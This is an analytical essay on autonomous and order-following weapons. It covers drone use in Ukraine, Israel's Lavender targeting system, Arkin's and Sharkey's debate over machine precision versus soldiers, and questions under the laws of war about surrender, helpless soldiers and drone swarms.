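South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun reportedly has an automatic mode. If that is right, sentry guns could fire at people automatically long before small drones could. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report also described remotely operated guns along Israel's border with Gaza, and cited an Israeli commander who expected to keep a person in the loop, at least at first. No public account shows either gun shooting someone in an automatic mode.

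DevDroid's guns, which are newer, also have an automatic mode, but the company says it has disabled it. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret is an air-defence weapon that targets aircraft and drones. The lack of reported shootings is fairly reassuring for a gun on a guarded border, because soldiers watch its cameras and would know if it fired. It is less reassuring for a turret on a robot at the front, where there may be no surviving witnesses.

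### What armies field late in 2026

Drones now carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But people may still control the weapons in an attack with no soldiers present. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three drones and two armed ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya with no Ukrainian troops nearby. Operators controlled all five machines. Operators also controlled the dozens of robots and drones that attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024, in what CSIS calls the first fully unmanned operation.

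Drones with some autonomy mostly home in on a target that an operator has locked, like the imaginary homing drone at the trench. Russia and Ukraine both field such drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that Russian operators still had to determine the target, but that their drones were increasingly able to pursue it afterwards. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its industry built nearly two million drones of all kinds. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* reported in October 2026 that the use of AI-enhanced drones had grown since then.

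There is less evidence of drones searching for targets on their own. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers, soldiers and analysts earlier in 2026 and concluded that weapons able to navigate, find, select and strike by themselves did not yet exist. But "Walrus", a mathematician it quotes who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected that to change within 18 months. A colleague called "Jack" said everyone was experimenting and nobody had properly solved reliability and identification. Kokhanovskyy's story is compatible with both remarks, since a single test in 2024 would not show that the technology was ready for regular use.

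Jamming gives armies a reason to switch from homing drones to searching drones. A homing drone needs a link until the pilot has found a target, and jammers can cut that link before then. A searching drone needs no link after launch, and one operator can launch many of them. Because neither kind needs a link on impact, film of a drone striking a soldier despite heavy jamming does not show which kind it was.

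Other armies have bought drones that could be used the same way. STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargu drones fly in formation, detect a mock vehicle and a group of people, and divide themselves between the two. Three drones with anti-personnel warheads dive at the people. The company has since said, in *KARGU receives advanced electronic warfare capabilities*, that the Kargu operates in 15 countries. The video doesn't prove that the software works in combat, and the countries that operate the Kargu may not let it choose targets. No public count exists of weapons that have searched for people and attacked them without approval. On present evidence, drones in Ukraine routinely home in on targets that a pilot has marked, but independent search for people is rare or well hidden.

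### Lavender and approval in twenty seconds

The best-documented case of software selecting people for attack did not involve an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza. Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely a person was to belong to an armed group, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers approved names from the list, and the air force then bombed those people, often at home. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

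Lavender counts as a decision-support system because a person approved each target and other people carried out the attack. An officer could remove a name from the target list, whereas nobody could remove the soldiers near Chasiv Yar as targets.

Critics think the difference was small in practice. Some of the officers told +972 that they spent about twenty seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. An officer could hardly find out in twenty seconds whether a man was a civilian.

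## Could order-following weapons be more precise than infantry?

Officers spent about twenty seconds on each name Lavender produced, which shows that people can choose targets carelessly, so a weapon would not have to be perfect to do better. Some researchers think order-following weapons could also do better than infantry because they could not panic or take revenge.

Whether order-following weapons would be more precise than infantry depends on which of three meanings of "precise" is used. *Hitting* means landing the shot where the user aimed it. *Choosing* means aiming at someone the law allows soldiers to attack. *Sparing* means leaving the people nearby unharmed.

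On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew fired a missile at a car in Kabul that they had followed for hours, believing that the driver was preparing a bombing for Islamic State. The missile hit the car accurately, but the crew had chosen the wrong target and failed to spare civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

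The same distinctions apply to infantry. A rifleman who fires at an enemy soldier and misses has chosen the right target but failed to hit it, and a grenade thrown through a window may kill the right man and the family behind him. A drone that always picked the right person might still harm more bystanders than a rifle, because its warhead scatters fragments.

### Arkin's case for machines

The best-known argument for machines comes from Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist whose work the US Army helped to fund. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly, mainly because they have no need to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may die if he waits to find out who is in it. A robot can wait because an army can accept losing it.

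Arkin also points out that designers can build robots without the anger and fear that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Robots could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and combine information from many sources faster than a person. Robots working alongside soldiers could record and report misconduct, which might discourage it.

Another of Arkin's reasons is scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. He cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing. The US Air Force's review of the Kabul strike found a similar problem, confirmation bias. A detector that scores each image separately is not swayed by an earlier interpretation, but it also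 cannot use earlier evidence, such as the several hours an aid worker spent on ordinary errands before the Kabul strike.

Most of these reasons concern choosing targets, and none has much to do with hitting them. Better sensors might also help to spare people near a target, if the software can use the sensors to count them.

Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he wrote that machines could eventually outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations where they assisted human troops. He had tested a prototype only in simulation and called his work "baby-steps". He opposed an immediate ban but supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards.

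His point about self-defence is persuasive, but it supports remote control as much as autonomy. The crew that struck Ahmadi's car was in no danger from him. Arkin notes that abuses with the Predator and Reaper drones happened with a human operator directly in charge, and he worries that distance numbs the people who kill. An autonomous weapon would remove the operator's emotions as well as the danger, but its users might not let it wait before attacking. A small attack drone has only minutes of battery left when it reaches the search area, and if it finds nobody it is usually lost anyway. So even when no soldier's life is at risk, the commander has a reason to set a low threshold for attack.

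### How soldiers behave and how often they misidentify people

Arkin's evidence that soldiers could behave better comes largely from a 2006 US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq, which 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered anonymously. In Arkin's summary, about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. About 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating someone.

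The team had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, according to the Sun Journal, so these troops were not typical of the whole force. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that those with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, and credited leadership and training. That can't be true of everyone, since one in ten admitted mistreatment, but the official was right to distinguish hostile thoughts from actions.

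*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives more detail on the soldiers' answers. Of those surveyed, 37% said they had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13% had needlessly damaged property, and 6% had needlessly hit or kicked someone. The paper puts the share who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant at 44%, whereas Arkin's list implies 55%, but on either figure many would not have reported it.

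Warner and colleagues then tested training, a much cheaper remedy than robots. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers in an American division in Iraq gave their own troops a 60-to-90-minute session on the treatment of civilians, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. The researchers surveyed one infantry brigade before and after the training. The share of soldiers who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% of 397 to 5.0% of 421, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

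The study had no untrained group for comparison over the same months, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, it suggests that the misconduct Arkin describes isn't a fixed feature of infantry. Any comparison between a future robot and soldiers should use well-trained soldiers whose officers take the subject seriously.

Arkin also cites wartime interviews by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only about 15% of the men he interviewed had fired at enemy positions. Later historians have doubted that Marshall collected the data he described. Arkin uses the finding to show how hard it is to turn people into effective fighters. But if Marshall was even partly right, men who held their fire also spared people, including some they were allowed to kill, whereas a working drone would rarely fail to fire.

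Neither survey measured how well soldiers tell fighters from civilians. A soldier who would never kick a prisoner may still mistake a farmer for a gunman. Friendly fire gives some idea of how often soldiers misidentify people, because it is rarely deliberate. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed 35 of their own, about a quarter of American combat deaths. Many of the 35 were in armoured vehicles, which are bigger and more distinctive than a person on foot.

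That quarter is a share of deaths, not an error rate, and it was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how often troops saw a friendly vehicle and held their fire, which armies seldom record. Friendly-fire figures may also understate the danger to civilians, who have no radio link to the shooter and no markings that the shooter has trained to recognise.

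### An idealised machine against real soldiers

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, thought that Arkin had described a machine that nobody knew how to build. Arkin's design centred on an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the army's rules for opening fire. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) pointed out that the governor has no sensors of its own and relies on recognition systems that others had yet to develop. If the camera software mistakes a wounded man for an armed one, the governor will apply the rules for armed men and approve the attack. The comparison with infantry therefore draws on soldiers' recorded failings, but nobody has had a chance to record the machine's.

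A Pentagon official told the *New York Times* that robots are not afraid and don't forget their orders. Sharkey replied that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. Fear causes some wrongful killings, but a weapon without fear will hold its fire only if it can also detect a reason to.

Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to choose targets correctly: good enough sensors, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which is hard to code. Even a weapon that performs a narrower task correctly can hit the wrong target. The Israeli Harpy checks whether a radar signal is friendly before it dives, but it cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on a school roof.

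Sharkey (2019) gives the example of a child who points an ice cream at a robot. An adult understands the gesture at once from the child's age and manner and the absence of any threat, but a shape-matching program lacks most of these cues. Human Rights Watch made the same point about a frightened civilian and a threatening fighter, who may move in similar ways. It said a soldier tells them apart by understanding their intentions, which a robot could not do.

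In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, contrasts a computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0" with a principle such as "treat people with respect". Anyone who understands the instruction knows exactly what to do, while the principle covers countless situations that its author never imagined. The laws of war fall somewhere between the two. Soldiers who break these laws usually understand what they require, but machines have struggled to follow abstract rules at all.

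Whether the killer understood the rule affects the remedy, even though it is no comfort to the victim. Training and punishment can influence a soldier who knows the rule and breaks it, as the brigade in Iraq suggests. A stricter rule about surrender will not help when software fails to detect that a man is surrendering.

Some of this criticism is out of date. In 2012 Sharkey thought machines might manage limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Small drones already carry software that detects people and vehicles. Language models can now apply rules written in ordinary words to situations nobody listed in advance, which weakens the claim that machines cannot handle abstract rules.

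Order-following weapons appeal to people because they use a fixed description of the target, which can be tested. A searching drone that matches outlines and heat is predictable, but it can't work out why a child is pointing an ice cream. A model that could work this out would be interpreting the scene, which would make it more like the trench guard and bring the same problems of testing and control. Designers can avoid this trade-off only where context hardly matters, such as a stretch of front line that every civilian has left.

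### What soldiers actually do

Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes idealise soldiers. In a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued that soldiers rarely weigh the morality of each killing. Infantry often don't aim at individuals. They lay down suppressive fire, shooting at a position to keep the enemy from shooting back, and use machine guns and grenades that affect a wide area. In an artillery attack, an observer requests fire, a separate team checks the coordinates for friendly troops and civilians, and the gun crew fires at people it can't see.

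Bogosian was answering the claim that death by machine is worse because no person deliberates over it. His description also matters for precision, because an autonomous weapon is often fairly compared with a machine gun sweeping a line of trees, and only sometimes with a marksman studying a face. He goes too far in calling the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use deadly force, an algorithm. Such rules often depend on whether someone shows hostile intent, which a soldier has to judge on the spot.

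In the earlier trench example, the answer depends on what the drone replaces. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that sending autonomous drones to clear a purely military trench, for a short and fixed time, may be no worse than shelling it, because gunners don't make fresh judgements while the shells are falling either. The drone might well be more selective than shelling, since a shell kills whoever is in the trench, while the drone attacks only when it detects a match with its target profile. Infantry, however, can shout to the men in the trench, wait, and take prisoners. If the drone replaces infantry, men who would have been captured may die.

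### Weapons that can only call off an attack

A more modest proposal uses software only to stop mistakes, like the language model that could call off strikes but not add targets. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with Arkin's governor, which has to reason about everything that is permissible. Users would give their weapon a target, and it would attack unless it detected something protected that the users had not expected, such as a red cross, a known hospital site or a signal of surrender. If it did, it would abort the attack and keep a record for later review.

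They note that an enemy might misuse the red cross to protect a military position. Such misuse is already unlawful. The weapon would also respond only to a symbol the attackers had not expected, so people could still decide to attack a site they had found to be fake.

Howard's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to the October 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which an American gunship killed 42 people. According to the US military's own investigation, the crew had taken off without the list of protected sites. The coordinates of their intended target led them to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted the target's description and settled on the hospital. Howard suggests loading weapons with the coordinates of places they must not attack, and making them recognise the red cross and red crescent, which usually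 appear on roofs in large, high-contrast form.

The people involved chose the wrong building and hit it accurately. Howard's coordinates would probably have prevented this if someone had loaded them. Emblem recognition might not have, because the investigators found that the crew could not readily see a red cross or red crescent at night.

If people choose wrongly in a fraction *h* of attacks, and the software recognises a fraction *v* of those mistakes in time, such a safeguard would reduce the fraction of wrongful attacks to *h*(1 − *v*). For example, if people are wrong in 10% of attacks and the software catches 60% of the mistakes, the remaining error rate is 4%. This calculation leaves out any lawful attacks that the software calls off by mistake.

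The software may fail in the same cases as the people, since smoke that hides a bandage from an operator will often hide it from a camera. Commanders who trust the safeguard may also take less care, which raises *h*. Either problem could spoil the result, but this is still the most convincing way for software to improve the choice of targets. It doesn't require an autonomous weapon, because armies could add the software to missiles and piloted drones whose targets people have already selected.

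### What drone hit rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes in Ukraine from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The software takes over from a pilot who might lose the radio link to jamming or lack the skill to finish the attack. CSIS adds that crews who used eight or nine drones on a target now often need only one or two.

The number of drones needed falls sharply as the success rate rises. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for one success, and (1 − *p*)/*p* of them fail. At a 15% success rate, a crew needs nearly seven drones on average, of which almost six fail. At 75%, it needs about 1.3, with one failure for every three successes.

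These figures are only a rough measure of whether drones hit their targets, because Ukrainian forces expect a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at an exact point on it. That may be accurate enough against a truck, but it may not be when the target is one of two people standing close together. The comparison is also between drones with and without the software, in a war full of jamming, and does not include infantry.

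A higher hit rate may help spare bystanders, because fewer stray drones come down with live warheads, but it doesn't help the pilot choose the right target. If the pilot marks a farmer by mistake, a drone with a 75% hit rate is about five times as likely to hit the farmer as one with a 15% hit rate. Correct identification therefore matters more when a weapon seldom misses.

### More strikes at a lower error rate

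Weapons with a lower error rate can also cause more wrongful deaths if they are used more often. Suppose infantry carry out 100 engagements and attack the wrong person in 10% of them, which makes 10 wrongful attacks. If order-following weapons attack the wrong person in only 4% of engagements, but are so cheap and safe to use that the army carries out 500, they will make 20 wrongful attacks.

| | Engagements | Share against the wrong person | Wrongful attacks |
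|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Order-following weapons, same use | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Order-following weapons, wider use | 500 | 4% | 20 |

The numbers are invented, but the rule is general. Total errors fall only if the number of engagements grows by a factor of less than the ratio of the two error rates, which here is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5. In this example, the more accurate weapon makes more errors in total if it is used in more than 250 engagements.

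CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day and that the cost of each strike is falling, which are both reasons to expect wider use. Sharkey wrote that an "illusion of accuracy" about remotely piloted drones had led armed forces to expand the area in which they fought. The ICRC responds to promises of greater precision by saying that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians.

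The ICRC's observation doesn't show that precise weapons caused the devastation, since cruder weapons might have killed even more civilians in the same wars. The extra engagements in the example may also replace more harmful attacks. If 400 of them take the place of artillery barrages on occupied villages, total harm could fall even though the drones themselves do more. A comparison should therefore count wrongful deaths from every weapon across a whole campaign, along with what the army achieved.

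### Accurate attacks on civilians in Kherson

Greater precision protects civilians only if the weapon's user wants to spare them. In Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro from Russian positions, pilots have used the accuracy of small drones to attack civilians. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity there and elsewhere on the river's right bank. Drone attacks in the area had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds since July 2024. The pilots watched live video as they attacked people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and they also struck ambulances.

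These pilots had several of the advantages that Arkin wanted for robots. They were out of their victims' reach, so they had no need to shoot first, and their cameras often showed clearly that the person below was a civilian. They were good at hitting their targets and, judged by their own intentions, at choosing them. Accuracy serves whatever purpose the user has, so treating it as a virtue of the weapon is a mistake.

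Arkin might reply that a robot programmed to obey the laws of war would have refused, but the army that buys the robot also decides how it is programmed. His argument works best for crimes that soldiers commit against their commanders' wishes, out of rage, boredom or grief. The UN commission found that the attacks in Kherson were widespread, systematic and part of a coordinated policy. A force with such a policy would give an order-following drone a target profile that included civilians, or "any person", and leave out the software that aborts attacks on ambulances.

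With autonomous drones, a campaign like the one in Kherson would no longer need pilots willing to look at each civilian and still attack. It might also leave less evidence, because a drone that searches by itself may send back no video. In Kherson, the pilots' video later helped investigators establish what had happened.

### A fair comparison

None of the figures above comes from a trial in which soldiers and machines judged the same people. The survey in Iraq recorded how troops behaved, the Gulf War figures count deaths but not correct decisions, and the Ukrainian hit rates cover only what happens after somebody has picked the target.

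*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* explains why a single score for the machine is not enough. A rifle that never fails in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and it will work better for a marine who keeps it clean than for a novice. Some apparent faults are the user's. A missile designed to home in on the strongest radio source is working correctly when it hits a civilian transmitter, and the commander who fired it near one should have foreseen that. The paper therefore recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones.

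One way to do that would be a large exercise with simulated weapons. Volunteers would play fighters, farmers, medics and soldiers trying to surrender, in proportions that match the places where the army means to use the weapon. The proportions matter because, as in the imaginary village, a small error rate can still make half the victims civilians. Four units would get the same intelligence and the same task. One would attack with rifles and grenades, one with piloted drones and one with order-following drones, and the fourth would call in artillery.

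Observers would score each meaning of precision separately. For hitting, they would measure how far the impact was from the point of aim. For choosing, they would record the person's status at the moment of attack, since a fighter may have dropped his weapon ten seconds earlier. For sparing, they would count everyone else within range of the blast. The order-following unit's score would include mistakes by the commander who set the target profile, area and time limit.

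The trial would also have to hold military success constant, because a weapon could avoid killing the wrong people by never firing. Arkin accepts a version of this condition when he asks for better conduct without worse performance. The testers could adjust the drone's threshold for firing until it stopped as many fighters as the infantry did, and then compare the wrongful attacks by each.

The trial would need about 280 independent encounters with protected people for each unit to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about as many again for any group the testers wanted to assess separately, such as the wounded or wheelchair users.

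An exercise can't reproduce the fear of death, which may be what makes soldiers shoot too soon, so infantry would probably make fewer mistakes in one than in combat. The drones would also do better than in combat if their developers had already trained the software on the same site or the same volunteers. The army would therefore have to keep counting mistakes after it fielded the weapon, and publish the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Outside investigators would have to establish who the dead were, because the weapon's records would list a farmer as a soldier if the software had classified him as one.

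## Can weapons that select people be used within the laws of war?

Even if an army held that exercise and its drones attacked fewer of the wrong people than its infantry did, its lawyers would still have to decide whether a commander may switch the drones on. Under the laws of war, people have duties for each attack they launch, so a good average does not make an unlawful attack lawful. The dispute is over whether someone can carry out those duties without knowing whom the weapon will strike.

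### The ICRC's argument

Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of fighting, applies to both Russia and Ukraine. It addresses some of its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC starts from this wording in arguing that people must judge whether an attack is lawful.

The ICRC's view is that each strike is a separate attack, which begins when the weapon is activated. The Protocol leaves room for dispute about this because it defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary". The ICRC reasons that activation is the last moment when a person can make a legal judgement. It also cites the CCW's rules on mines as a precedent, since they apply several duties that normally concern attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

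The commander can judge every possible strike in advance only if the targets' legal status is likely to stay the same until the weapon reaches them. An enemy submarine will still be a military objective in an hour. A civilian truck carrying troops to the front is a military objective only until they get out. A soldier may surrender or lose consciousness within seconds. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

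The ICRC's conclusion is about risk. It does not claim that existing law already bans every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, which is partly why it wants a treaty that would. Its argument also depends on how much time passes. A soldier firing from a trench will almost certainly still be a lawful target five seconds later, but after twenty minutes he may be unconscious or waving a white flag.

### Civilians who may be fighting

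Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics exaggerate how much a weapon would need to understand. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that whether the law allows someone to be attacked depends mostly on what they wear and do, and seldom on what they think. In a war between regular armies, a uniform is enough. A civilian who shoots at troops, marks targets for attack or delivers ammunition to the front line loses protection whatever the motive. Heller cites the ICRC's own 2009 guidance, under which direct participation in hostilities depends on the objective purpose of an act, not on the person's state of mind.

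This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon would need empathy, but a camera cannot see every objective fact. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot obey the law, lists several kinds of participation that are hard to detect. A man standing on a roof may be a lookout, and a woman on the phone may be directing mortar fire.

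Heller also discusses a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He thinks the case depends mainly on whether the guns are real, which software might determine better than a nervous soldier. Software could also translate the mother's shouts. But he concedes that a human would be better at recognising that the children are playing if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing clear.

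The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. Wood concludes from this that in wars where fighters wear no uniforms and many civilians carry guns, troops should hold their fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. An order-following weapon could apply a version of this rule if its target profile described a person firing at troops instead of a person with a rifle. It would miss the lookout, but the law does not require an army to attack every lawful target.

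In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) points out that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was near, and would do nothing wrong by stopping. He considers this a serious limit on the weapon's military value, though he accepts that stopping enemy fire just by circling overhead would be useful.

A detector's confidence score does not measure legal doubt, because seeing a rifle does not reveal why someone is carrying it. A soldier who is unsure can wait, shout or ask someone, but a weapon can do something similar only if its designers anticipated the kind of doubt that arises.

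### The many ways of surrendering

The Protocol protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Buchan writes in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* that the rule developed because there is no military need to target people who have surrendered.

Heller and Wood both emphasise the word "clearly". A surrendering soldier has to make his intention plain, and the enemy does not have to guess it. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a soldier on land usually does this by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, or by ceasing fire, waving a white flag and coming out of shelter with his hands up. Heller thinks software can learn to recognise these patterns, much as it learns to recognise uniforms. Wood writes that some existing autonomous systems already can.

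The ICRC's recent paper expresses more doubt that the signs are uniform. The United States and Canada interpret a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium interpret it as surrender. A sensor may also mistake a man bending to put down his rifle for one about to raise it. Developers could solve some of these problems by making the weapon spare anyone who shows any of these signs, whichever interpretation is right.

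Soldiers could easily deceive a weapon that spared anyone who seemed to be surrendering. They could raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is *perfidy*, which the law forbids because it makes armies less willing to accept real surrenders. Sparrow, whose argument is ethical rather than legal, concludes that a weapon would have to distinguish a real intention to surrender from a false one. Heller replies that perfidy also fools human soldiers, which is why people still try it, and that a machine could wait longer before firing because it has no life to protect.

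Even a weapon that recognised every surrender could not take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrendered to a machine, with no troops nearby to collect them, might be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. This weakens Buchan's rationale for the rule against attacking people who surrender, because an army has a military reason to attack people who will soon return to the fighting.

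Ukraine has found one way around the problem, using piloted drones. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), by two American military lawyers, William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier contacts a hotline and goes to an agreed place, where he raises both hands in front of a small drone. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then uses it to lead him to Ukrainian troops. In the lawyers' view, he has surrendered once he follows the operator's directions, even if the drone is unarmed.

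Some lawyers think that ground troops can never surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take them into custody. After receiving legal advice to that effect, American helicopter pilots in Iraq killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer the more common view that whether troops can surrender to an aircraft depends on the circumstances. The Ukrainian procedure works because people answer the hotline, acknowledge the gesture and warn other units not to shoot. A searching drone with no radio link can do no more than leave a surrendering man alone, and the next drone will have to recognise his surrender again.

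### The unconscious soldier

Heller's argument about conduct is little help with an unconscious soldier, who makes no gesture. The law still protects him. It forbids attacks on anyone who is recognised as out of the fight or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, so an attacker cannot escape the rule just by failing to notice.

A wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target, even if his leg is shattered. The weapon would therefore have to detect whether he can still defend himself, which is harder than detecting blood or a bandage. The ICRC adds that wounded soldiers may gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help, and a sensor could easily register either as a threat.

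People also find it difficult to recognise when someone is helpless, and the law makes allowances. Under the Rendulic rule, from a war-crimes judgment known as the Hostages Case, courts assess commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench with the crew of a fast jet firing on it from above. The infantry can hear screams and look at a man before shooting him, so the law expects them to recognise that he is helpless. It does not expect this of the jet's crew, who can see almost nothing.

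### The comparison with artillery

Gunners are in much the same position as that crew. Their shells kill men who are fighting, unconscious or have just raised their hands, yet artillery is lawful. A searching drone can be more selective than a shell, and developers might train it to spare men with raised hands. It seems odd for the law to permit the shell but forbid a more selective weapon.

Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, which usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five of the civilians, perhaps because a mop looks like a rifle. Wood argues that if the target's military value justifies even the bomb, the attacker may use the drone, and in fact must, because the law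 requires the choice of weapon to minimise harm to civilians.

Critics could object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone aims at her. Wood answers that only people can attack, so the commander makes one attack, directed at the command centre, and the dead civilians count as incidental harm. The ICRC relies on the same treaty definition as Wood but treats every strike as a separate attack, so it considers the strike on the cleaner to be directed at a civilian.

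Wood's answer is not quite convincing. The bomb destroys the command centre, but the drone leaves it standing and shoots the people inside one at a time, so it is hard to argue that the building was the target. Civilians who work in a military building are still civilians. But if the law is read as permitting only the bomb, more of these civilians would die. The example also limits the attacker to two weapons. If a piloted drone were available, its operator might recognise the mop. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible.

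The law forbids making a helpless soldier "the object of attack", which is one reason to think that a weapon that selects each person brings stricter duties than one that strikes a place. When gunners shell a trench, their target is the position, and a wounded man dies because he is in it. A drone that selects people strikes him because its sensors have matched him. However, armies also shell soldiers in open fields, where there is nothing to hit except people, so this distinction alone does not show that the duties are stricter.

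A better reason is what the attacker could have known. Wood himself ties the standard of care to the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting. A small drone may come within a few metres of its target, closer than most riflemen. If a rifleman at that distance should recognise that a man is unconscious, the drone's user should not be able to plead ignorance as a gunner several kilometres away could. This should hold even if the drone sent back no video, because somebody chose a drone that sends none. If that were an excuse, armies could reduce their legal duties by buying worse equipment.

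Gunners can also carry out the duty to call off an unlawful attack, because an observer who sees civilians or white flags can stop a barrage between rounds. But nobody can recall a shell in flight, and Heller notes that a cruise missile may fly for up to 15 minutes while the situation at its target changes. A searching drone without a radio link can't be called off during its twenty minutes in the air either, and unlike the missile, it has no particular target chosen by a person.

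The artillery comparison shows that an attack can be lawful even if the attacker cannot see who is surrendering. But it does not follow that someone using a drone with a camera owes the people in front of it as little as a gunner would.

### When nobody can survive

The Protocol also forbids denial of quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may break this rule, depending on the circumstances, and that the danger is greatest when an army uses them in large numbers, including in swarms.

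A single drone with one explosive charge may kill one man in a trench and leave the others free to surrender to the infantry. If a commander sends thirty drones against eight men, the drones that remain after the first few strikes may still classify the wounded as targets. Shelling can also kill the wounded, but a shell does not search for them. A swarm searches until it runs out of drones, time or people to target, and a commander who sends far more drones than there are men can predict that it will run out of people first.

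If the commander sincerely wishes that the drones could recognise surrender, Sparrow thinks whether they have broken the rule depends on how lawyers interpret it. The commander has not broken it if it forbids only deliberately denying the enemy any chance to surrender, but may have if it also requires armies to protect that chance. Armies don't normally have to invite the enemy to surrender before attacking, which favours the narrower reading. But that reading offers little protection if it excuses a commander who hoped for survivors but sent a swarm that would predictably kill everyone.

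Limiting how many drones attack at once would address much of this concern. An army could send two drones, look at the trench with a third, unarmed drone, and give the survivors time to come out before deciding whether to send more. This would lose some of the speed that makes swarms attractive, but a person would again judge who was still fighting.

### Short attacks and long searches

Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A weapon on a tight leash travels fast or over a short distance, towards a few targets that someone is watching at launch and can check for signs of surrender. Sparrow compares this to a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders during that time, its sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime.

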